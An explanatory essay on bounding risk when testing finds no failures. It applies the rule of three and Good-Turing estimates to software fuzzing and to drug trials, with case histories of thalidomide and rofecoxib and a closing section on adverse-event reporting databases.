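Suppose that every patient who takes a new drug has the same unknown probability *p* of suffering a particular harm, and that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. Each patient escapes the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* patients in a trial escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still leave at least a 5% chance of this happening. They find it by solving

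(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer the harm, and that would still be consistent with the trial's result. For a million fuzzing runs without a crash, the limit is three in a million. At that rate, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would crash the program about every five and a half minutes.

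The 95% means that if the true probability were above the limit, fewer than 5% of trials of that size would show no harm. The chance that the true probability is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the harm seemed before the trial. Researchers who want more confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the limit to about 4.6/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this more flexible calculation for small early studies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the rule of three only for samples of more than 30. With ten patients, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact figure is about 26%.

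The rule gives a maximum, which can be far above the true figure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance also uses the rule to assign a frequency to harms that doctors first report after a drug goes on sale. A side effect that affects one patient in a million will probably not occur among 3,000 trial patients, so the guidance could lead a company to list it as affecting up to one in 1,000.

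### Undiscovered species

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. A fuzzer can also record which code each input ran, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) shows how to learn more from that record with methods from ecology. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest never catch every species, so they estimate what they missed from the rare species they caught. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each path through the program as a species.

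His main tool comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes during the Second World War. The Germans picked three-letter keys from a book and used some more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next message would use a key his team had not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is

*f*₁/*n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of keys seen exactly once and *n* is the number of messages.

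Suppose a birdwatcher sees 20 birds: nine sparrows, five pigeons, three blackbirds, a heron, a wren and a kingfisher. She has seen three species exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 3/20, or 15%. The reasoning is to cross each bird off her list in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 19. It does for all but the heron, the wren and the kingfisher. Three of the 20 birds would therefore have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19, and the next bird has about the same chance of being new.

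The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate on a simplified simulation of the codebreakers' problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message uses a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and compared its progress after 12 and 24 hours:

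| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to whether to keep searching because it depends so heavily on luck. The Good-Turing estimate supports carrying on after 12 hours and stopping after 24. Someone who looked only at the last row might have done the opposite, because AFL seemed to have nothing left to find at 12 hours and had just found something at 24.

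Ecologists also estimate the total number of species by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, so the formula gives a total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the first estimate was probably about 18% too high.

### From new paths to new bugs

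What testers most want to know is the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a bug they have not yet found. They cannot measure it directly without knowing where the undiscovered bugs are. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out a chain of limits that testers can use instead:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ expected number of new elements per input.

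The discovery probability is the chance that the next input does something new, such as reaching a branch of the program that no earlier input reached. Any input that reveals a new bug does something new, so the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals a new bug, cannot exceed the discovery probability. The risk is usually lower, because most new behaviour is harmless. This upper limit holds only if testers, like Böhme, count a crash as new behaviour even when the input follows a familiar path.

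The second limit is higher because one input can reach many new elements at once. If one input in 100 enters a new function with 1,000 branches, the discovery probability is 0.01, but the expected number of new branches per input is 10.

For crashes alone, the rule of three often gives a lower upper bound than the Good-Turing estimate. AFL tried 124.8 million inputs on libjpeg-turbo in 24 hours without a crash, so the rule puts the probability of a crash below about 0.024 in a million, some 30 times lower than the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new path. The Good-Turing estimate is useful because it shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour, and it also works when a run has produced crashes.

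Böhme argues that testing can show that bugs are absent with a likelihood of 1 minus the discovery probability. This is too strong, because the clinic's date form certainly contains a bug but is very unlikely to fail on the next random input.

### Estimates that are too high or too low

When testers apply the Good-Turing formula to lines or branches, it estimates the last quantity in the chain, which may be far higher than the discovery probability. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which most runs pass through 20 to 30 elements and a few pass through about 1,000. After 99 runs, four elements have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run is the first of the long ones, and it raises the number of elements seen once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although no probability can exceed 1.

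Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen in no other run. In the example, that count rises from two to three, so their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. They adapted the method from Ma and Chao, who were inspired by a form of Chinese poetry in which certain characters tend to occur together.

They tested both estimates on eight real programs, using AFL++, a successor to AFL, set to ignore coverage. In the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and the old one after almost six hours. But on libpcap, which captures network traffic, both estimates reached the chosen level more than nine hours late.

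Even the new estimate was far above the actual risk of finding a bug. On four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, it was about 40 to 350 times too high, compared with about 125 to 3,600 times for the old one. Lee and Böhme describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but their figures show errors only about 3 to 20 times smaller.

With a coverage-guided fuzzer, the estimate can be too low instead. The fuzzer that has to produce a file beginning with BIRD changes one letter at a time, so it cannot produce BIRD on its next attempt while it has only AAAA to work from. Once it has saved BIRA, its chance of producing BIRD on the next attempt is one in 1,024. If there is a bug just past the header, the risk of triggering it has also risen from zero to about one in 1,024, but most of the fuzzer's record comes from attempts that could not have reached the bug.

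In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for fuzzers that ignore coverage substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the risk is really that low.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different errors. Counting every new element in a run separately raises the estimate, while including inputs from before the fuzzer improved lowers it. The overall result depends on the fuzzer and the formula, as Lee and Böhme found when they switched coverage guidance back on. They tried two formulas that Böhme and colleagues had designed to correct for adaptive bias:

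- **Reset** counts only elements seen once since the fuzzer last saved a new input, but divides by all the inputs since the start. It was too low for all eight programs, typically by a factor of about 2,600.
- **Mean Local** keeps a separate record for each saved input. It was typically about 70 times too high, partly because it assigns a high value to saved inputs that the fuzzer has not yet used. Counting runs instead of elements reduced this to about 33 times.

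An estimate that is too high wastes computer time, but one that is too low may lead someone to release a dangerous program. A cautious tester should therefore prefer Mean Local, despite its large errors.

Another possible remedy is to wait until the number of elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, when adaptive bias may be negligible. After 24 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had still seen 95 elements exactly once and only 42 exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the idea, partly on artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code.

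A fuzzer may also stop making progress because of how it searches. Schiller (2026) found that periodically restarting a coverage-guided fuzzer helped it find more bugs, apparently because the inputs it had saved were limiting its search. A long spell without discoveries therefore does not necessarily mean that there is little left to find.

### The cost of one more bug

Running the same fuzzer on more machines is an inefficient way to find the bugs it has missed. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs. Each doubling of the number of machines yielded about as many additional bugs as the previous doubling, or fewer, in the same time. If the first additional bug takes two machines, the next might take four and the one after that eight.

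This happens because many of the remaining bugs are extremely rare. Suppose one bug appears once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, a third once in 4,000, and so on. After a million inputs, the fuzzer has probably found most of the bugs that appear more often than once in a million. In another million inputs, it will find roughly one more. The pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare or if only one remained.

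Finding known bugs again takes much less computing power than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk calculate that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the same vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. They divided the times from single-machine runs by 512 instead of running 512 machines, so this result follows from their assumption that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. The rise in computing power needed to find new bugs does come from their observations, and it is probably steeper in practice. In a small trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share discoveries did little better than 32 fuzzers that ignored coverage.

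A defender's clean result offers limited protection against an attacker with more computers. Suppose one input in ten million triggers a flaw. A defender who tries a million inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker with 100 times as many machines can try 100 million inputs in the same time and is almost certain to find it. The defender's upper limit of three triggering inputs per million was correct, but the flaw was much rarer than that, and the attacker made enough attempts to find it.

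Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing in a month with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for another month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. By their law, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines, double Google's number, finds at least one at about 15% or less. That figure looks too low. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 for each doubling (5/log₂ 100). If the discoveries are independent, the attacker would have a better than even chance of finding at least one.

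The law also assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer. An attacker with a better harness or a better way of detecting failures may find bugs that the defender's fuzzer could never reveal, however many machines ran it. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend investing in smarter fuzzers once the current one stops finding bugs. A short run on every program is still worthwhile, because it finds the bugs that any attacker would find first.

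### What the limits assume

All these limits apply only to inputs or patients like those in the test. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net that cannot trap species smaller than its mesh. If a fuzzer types ten random characters into the clinic's form, it will almost never produce a date, let alone 29 February 1900. A million runs without a failure would put an upper limit on how often random text causes one, but testers would learn almost nothing about patients, who type dates. Testers could instead draw inputs from a record of what patients type. The limit would then apply to patients, but still not to attackers, who choose inputs they expect to cause a failure.

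A drug trial may include few of the people most at risk. If 30 of the 3,000 patients are over 85 and none of them suffers the harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in ten on the risk for that age group. The rule also applies only if the tests are independent. If a program always responds to an input in the same way, running that input a million times provides no more evidence than running it once.

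The limits also assume that someone would notice the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. If they recognise a share *d* of the cases that occur, the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*).

If doctors recognise one case in ten, the limit from 3,000 patients rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes can't detect when the clinic's form accepts an impossible date, so *d* is zero for that failure and no number of runs would give a limit.

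None of these calculations accounts for how bad a failure would be. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three gives the same limit of one in 1,000 whether that reaction is a headache or death. Among a million users, that limit would allow up to 1,000 headaches or up to 1,000 deaths. A regulator therefore has to consider how severe a harm could be before deciding whether a trial was large enough.

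Researchers have begun to estimate severity from test results too. In some forms of fuzzing, testers measure how much a program's behaviour differs between similar inputs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) proposes estimating the risk of a larger difference from those seen so far, using a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict extreme floods. This could help when a worse failure is a larger value of something the testers already measure, such as a longer delay before the clinic's website responds, but not when it is a new kind of failure.

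## Drug harms that trials missed

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company normally has to show that the drug is safe and that it works, generally through at least two well-controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains. Researchers usually assign patients at random to receive either the new drug or a placebo or older drug, then compare the results. Most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news service MDedge. If 500 patients take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as six in 1,000, by the rule of three.

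Before enrolling anyone, researchers write a protocol that states who may take part, how long treatment lasts, and the primary endpoint, which is the main outcome the trial is designed to measure. The protocol resembles a test script with its inputs and expected result. Fixing the endpoint early stops researchers from looking through dozens of outcomes afterwards and reporting the most flattering one. They also choose a number of patients that gives them a good chance of detecting a difference in that endpoint.

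Trials also include some open search, because doctors record adverse events that the protocol does not name. But a trial large enough to show that a drug relieves pain may be far too small to show that it causes heart attacks.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957, and its main attraction was its apparent safety. Mice survived doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half the mice in a test group at 300 milligrams per kilogram. Botting explains in *The History of Thalidomide* that the mice survived because they absorbed so little of the drug. Grünenthal's researchers never measured how much reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the drug's British distributor, Distillers, suspected that absorption was the problem. When he later gave mice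 a finely ground version in sugar solution, it was highly toxic.

The evidence from patients was just as weak. The first clinical report covered 300 people, with no placebo group and no mention of how long they took the drug. Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before women took it. Grünenthal says its testing met the standards of the time. Botting disagrees, noting that the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, had mated rats that were taking it and examined their young.

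The first harm doctors noticed from thalidomide was nerve damage. In October 1959, a German neurologist told the drug's maker, Grünenthal, about three patients who had taken it for a year. The company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although pharmacists and doctors had been reporting tingling and cold hands and feet since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases.

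By then the drug had also been harming embryos for more than four years. If a woman took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, her child could have very short or missing limbs (phocomelia) and damage to the ears, eyes or internal organs. The first affected child was born in December 1956, before the main launch, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had received samples at work.

German doctors knew by early 1961 that they faced an epidemic of birth defects, but they struggled to find the cause. In August the paediatrician Weicker had details of 20 cases, and five of the mothers had mentioned thalidomide. He dismissed the drug as the cause because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births. Another paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, asked one parent about new medicines, but the ten the parent listed did not include thalidomide. In November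 he visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken it. Weicker rechecked his records at Lenz's suggestion and found 34 cases in which the mother had used the drug. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November.

In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had linked thalidomide to birth defects five months earlier. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961, three babies with similar limb defects were born at his hospital. The hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year, and he had never seen a case there before. The only drug in all three mothers' notes was thalidomide. He persuaded the hospital to stop using it on 13 June. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost. McBride's warning to Distillers' Australian representatives did not reach the company in Britain until 21 November. Together with Lenz's findings,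 it led the companies to withdraw the drug in both Germany and Britain.

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), and an unknown number of miscarriages. Some experts still doubted the link after the drug's withdrawal. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some women had taken thalidomide and had healthy children, while others had affected children and said they had never taken it. The first group had mostly taken it outside the dangerous period of pregnancy, and some of the second had taken medicines that didn't name it as an ingredient. Warkany later said the real proof was that the epidemic ended after the drug left the market.

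American families largely escaped thalidomide's harms because of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An American company applied for approval in September 1960, and approval would have been automatic if the agency had not objected within 60 days. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate, and later submissions did not satisfy her. Kim and Scialli stress in *Thalidomide* (2011) that she did not know about the birth defects. She knew about the nerve damage, and the application recommended the drug for insomnia in pregnancy, so she asked what it might do to a fetus. The company had no data. Kelsey had used one unexpected result to decide what to ask next, as an exploratory tester does.

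The company had already given free samples to more than a thousand doctors, who passed them to an estimated 20,000 patients. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 American cases, compared with more than 2,500 in Germany.

FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits this near miss with helping to pass the 1962 Drug Amendments, which greatly strengthened the agency's powers. Botting singles out the requirement that the FDA oversee every stage of a drug's development, which would have covered those free samples. In 1966 the agency laid the foundation for three standard sets of animal tests, which cover fertility, birth defects and the period around birth. Software testers similarly add a regression test after finding a bug by exploration.

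### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Older drugs of this type, such as naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Researchers linked these problems to an estimated 16,500 deaths a year in the United States. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, so Merck hoped it would cause fewer stomach problems.

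*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported a trial known as VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either rofecoxib, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or naproxen. The primary endpoint was a confirmed ulcer, perforation, obstruction or bleed in the upper gut, and the protocol set out the evidence needed to confirm each one. Over a median of nine months, these events were clearly less common with rofecoxib, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years (the equivalent of following 100 patients for one year), than with naproxen, at 4.5.

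In the VIGOR trial, there were 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues described this as a lower rate with naproxen, and suggested that naproxen protected the heart. This was plausible, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. But the trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them.

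If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks (1 − 4/17 ≈ 0.76), a remarkably large effect. With so few cases, this estimate was very uncertain, and the data were also compatible with a reduction of only 30%. Naproxen could therefore have explained the difference, but nobody had tested whether it protected the heart, and the alternative was that a popular new drug was causing heart attacks.

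The published count was also incomplete. *Expression of Concern* (2005), by the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, announced that the data they had received left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. With these included, the count was 20 against four, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* (2005). Merck replied that the three had happened after the trial's cut-off date for such events. The omission made the difference look smaller, but the published count of 17 against four was already a strong warning.

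Stronger evidence came from APPROVe, Merck's trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. The researchers assigned 2,586 patients to a standard dose of the drug or a placebo for three years (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). They planned in advance how to confirm and analyse cardiovascular events, following Merck's standard procedures for its rofecoxib studies.

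| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a harmful blood clot or related event | 46 | 26 |
| Rate per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The placebo could not have protected the heart. The researchers stopped treatment on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

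In APPROVe, the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and then diverged. It would be risky to conclude from this that shorter use was safe, because Bresalier and colleagues noticed the pattern only after they had the results, the numbers were small, and the difference in VIGOR had appeared sooner, though at double the dose.

Estimates of the total harm are much less certain than the finding that the drug was harmful. Graham, Campen and colleagues studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, and compared people who had serious heart disease with others who had taken similar painkillers. FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* gives their upper estimate of how many American cases rofecoxib might have caused. A heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other, so researchers cannot count these cases directly.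 They have to estimate the extra risk and multiply it by the amount of use.

When millions of people take a drug, a small uncertainty in each person's risk becomes a large uncertainty in the number of people harmed. Bresalier and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib multiplied the risk of a clot-related event by 1.92, but their data were compatible with values from 1.19 to 3.11. If users had the same underlying risk as the placebo group, 0.0078 events per patient-year, 10 million patient-years of use would cause about 15,000 extra events at the lower value (0.0078 × 0.19 × 10 million) and about 165,000 at the higher one.

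### Three babies and thousands of heart attacks

McBride suspected thalidomide after three cases, but doctors around the world saw rofecoxib users have heart attacks for years without being able to tell that the drug was responsible. The main difference was how common each condition was without the drug. The O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University estimates that the hereditary form of phocomelia, the limb defect linked to thalidomide, affects perhaps a dozen children a year.

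McBride's hospital delivered about 380 babies in the five weeks between his first case and his third. If one baby in 10,000 normally had such defects, which is a generous estimate, the chance of three or more cases was roughly one in 100,000. With so many hospitals in the world, a coincidence like that will occasionally happen in one of them. But McBride also checked what the mothers had in common, and he found only one drug.

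At the rates in APPROVe, 100 patients like those in the trial would have about 0.69 heart attacks a year if they all took rofecoxib, compared with 0.27 without it. A doctor treating them all would see about one extra heart attack every two and a half years, usually in a patient old enough that a heart attack would not be surprising.

A trial has the same difficulty. Let *p*₀ be the share of patients who suffer a harm without the drug, and *p*₁ the share who suffer it with the drug. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, each group needs about

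*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

patients. The top of the fraction measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the extra risk.

Suppose a drug harms one extra patient in 1,000. If the harm is a heart attack and 1% of patients would have had one anyway, the rate is 0.01 without the drug (*p*₀) and 0.011 with it (*p*₁), so a trial needs about 163,000 patients in each group to detect the increase. If the harm never occurs without the drug, there is a 95% chance of at least one case among 3,000 patients taking it, and one case may be enough to make a doctor suspicious.

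### How a harm escapes

Two other drugs show how trials can miss harms that appear late or in few people. Early trials of fialuridine, an experimental treatment for hepatitis B, lasted four weeks or less. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began a longer trial with 15 patients. Seven of them developed liver failure after two months or more of treatment, and five died. The shorter trials had missed this harm, and the longer one revealed it before the drug reached the market.

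Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in August 2001 after patients suffered severe, sometimes fatal muscle breakdown. The reaction was rare overall but much more likely in people who also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, which raised the amount of cerivastatin in their blood.

| Why trials miss the harm | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It is too rare | Muscle breakdown with cerivastatin | More patients |
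| It comes too late | Liver failure with fialuridine | Longer treatment and follow-up |
| It affects people outside the trial | Users of cerivastatin who also took gemfibrozil | Patients more like the eventual users |
| Nobody looks for it | Birth defects with thalidomide | Someone who thinks to ask |
| It resembles a common disease | Heart attacks with rofecoxib | A large comparison with a placebo |
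| Researchers see it and explain it away | Heart attacks in VIGOR | A trial that can test the explanation |

A trial can miss a harm in several of these ways at once. VIGOR excluded anyone who needed aspirin or had suffered a heart attack in the previous year. Even so, 4% of its patients had a history of heart disease or stroke for which they should have been taking aspirin, and this group made up 38% of the patients who had heart attacks. A trial with more such patients would probably have revealed the danger sooner, though the researchers had good reason not to expose them to it.

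More of the same testing reliably solves only the first two problems. Thalidomide harmed many of the embryos exposed to it. McBride found severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken it in pregnancy. A trial of a million men would have missed this harm, but if that rough figure is right, 20 exposed pregnancies would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one affected baby (1 − 0.8²⁰).

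An explanation can be more dangerous than missing data because it gives people a reason to stop looking. Weicker suspected the right drug in August 1961 but ruled it out because of a false report about America. The naproxen explanation lasted four years despite early doubts. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that researchers raised concerns about the heart risks of such drugs in 2001, and that a 2002 analysis of unpublished VIGOR data showed a significant increase in serious clot-related events.

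### How often new risks emerge

Thalidomide and rofecoxib are famous because they were disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often trials miss harms. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) is a better guide. It tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, safety announcements by the agency, and new boxed warnings, which are the most prominent warnings on a drug's label.

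There were 123 such events, and they affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 announcements and only three withdrawals from the market. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. That is the time until the FDA acted, so the first patients may have been harmed much earlier.

Events were about twice as common among drugs that received accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on earlier and less direct evidence of benefit. They were also nearly twice as common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline. Drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, which suggests that haste wasn't the cause, though those drugs may have been easier to assess.

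A high rate can also reflect careful monitoring, since a regulator that never looked for problems after approval would have a rate of zero. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told MDedge that the announcements show the FDA is doing a good job of following drugs after approval.

Newer figures cover narrower groups of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examines 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That share isn't directly comparable with the earlier 32%, because it includes ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. Without those, there were six boxed warnings, four announcements and two withdrawals, so at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event of the kind Downing and colleagues counted. Harms from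 the newer drugs have also had less time to emerge.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. None of these percentages means much without a definition of what was counted, but they all support continuing to look for harms after approval.

### Would better scripts have been enough?

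Someone who favours planned tests could reply that these harms were missed because the plans were bad. Botting makes this case for thalidomide, and has no doubt that the tests Britain introduced in the early 1960s would have caught the harm. Somers gave the drug to pregnant rabbits as soon as he heard about the birth defects, and within five months he had published evidence of young with shortened front legs.

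*Are animal models predictive for humans?* takes the opposite view. It quotes a specialist who found that thalidomide caused birth defects "only occasionally" across dozens of strains and species. Botting attributes many of the negative results to poor technique. Some researchers probably gave animals a solution in which the drug had already broken down, and others may not have realised that rats eat deformed pups.

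Botting's argument is stronger for rabbits, since Somers got the same effect at a fifth of his original dose. The tests available in 1957 might still not have been enough. The meprobamate study used rats, and thalidomide more often kills a rat embryo than deforms it. The surviving pups might have looked normal, though a researcher who counted them might have noticed that the litters were small. The later rules required tests in two species and checks for dead embryos as well as deformed ones. Regulators had learned from thalidomide much of what these scripted tests needed to include.

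The danger of rofecoxib was easier to foresee. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* describes how laboratory studies raised concern about the heart before there were any clinical data. Researchers knew that COX-2 in blood vessels could produce prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots, and that rofecoxib reduced signs of it in urine. The VIGOR team had independent committees review cardiovascular events because it thought naproxen might prevent some clots. But the team collected this information for a later analysis of several trials combined, and planned no separate analysis for VIGOR. A placebo-controlled trial with heart attacks as an endpoint could have tested the concern years earlier.

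So the objection is largely right about rofecoxib and partly right about thalidomide, but it helps less with the next drug. Before approval, a company's scientists can usually think of many harms that a drug might cause, and they can't run a trial of 163,000 patients per group for each. Once one of those harms happens, it looks obvious. The drugs that Downing and colleagues followed had all gone through the stricter testing introduced after thalidomide, and nearly a third still needed a new warning, an announcement or a withdrawal. Their figures do not separate unexpected harms from known side effects that proved worse than expected, so they cannot show how many a better script would have caught.

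## Detecting harms from voluntary reports

Widukind Lenz and William McBride, working on opposite sides of the world, each gathered cases of harm from thalidomide, with no shared system for comparing them. Governments responded to the disaster by setting up spontaneous reporting, in which anyone who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can tell a national centre. Nobody tells the reporters which harms to look for. Doctors and patients usually report voluntarily, while drug companies must pass on the reports they receive.

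In 1964, Britain introduced the Yellow Card scheme, named after the card that doctors filled in. The World Health Organization (WHO) began to combine national reports a few years later. Its global database has its origins in 1968 and receives reports from over 160 countries, according to the profile *VigiBase* (2026). The database reached 10 million reports in October 2014, according to *New milestone for VigiBase* (Reactions Weekly, 2014). By the end of 2025 it held 42.4 million, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

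According to *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, a report gives the patient's age and sex, the reaction with its dates and outcome, the drugs the patient was taking and why, and which of them the reporter suspects of causing the reaction. Each symptom gets a standard term from a medical dictionary, so "can't hear" and "gone deaf" can be filed under the same heading. The national centre reviews the report and sends it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the WHO database.

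The mix of people who send reports differs between countries. Patients and other consumers sent 53% of the American reports that identified the type of reporter, and doctors sent 25%, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres, who excluded reports about COVID-19 vaccines. In Japan, doctors sent 71%. Many reports are also incomplete. About 40% of the American reports lack the patient's age, and 46% lack the patient's sex.

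In the United States, the FDA has published new drug adverse event reports daily instead of quarterly since August 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is replacing seven databases that together processed about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA. The agency planned to include all the products it regulates, from vaccines to tobacco, by the end of May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change what companies have to submit. Outsiders can now see reports sooner, but faster publication does not fill in missing details such as the patient's age.

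### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose a database contains 30 reports of strokes in people taking a drug. The National Academies' *Pharmacovigilance*, which records a workshop on drug safety, uses this example to show how little such a count means alone. Thirty strokes would be alarming among 1,000 users but unremarkable among ten million elderly ones. Nobody can calculate the risk from the database because it doesn't show how many people took the drug or how many strokes went unreported.

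Analysts instead ask whether strokes make up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. This is disproportionality analysis, and it starts from a table with four counts:

| | Reports with the event | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

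PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/(*bc*).

When the event is a small share of all reports, the two ratios are nearly equal. The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. With *N* reports in the database, the expected number is

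*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N*,

and *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, an analysis of reports about a group of diabetes drugs, gives the formula

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)].

An IC of 0 means the count is what chance would produce. Each additional point is a doubling, so an IC of 2 means roughly four times as many reports as expected.

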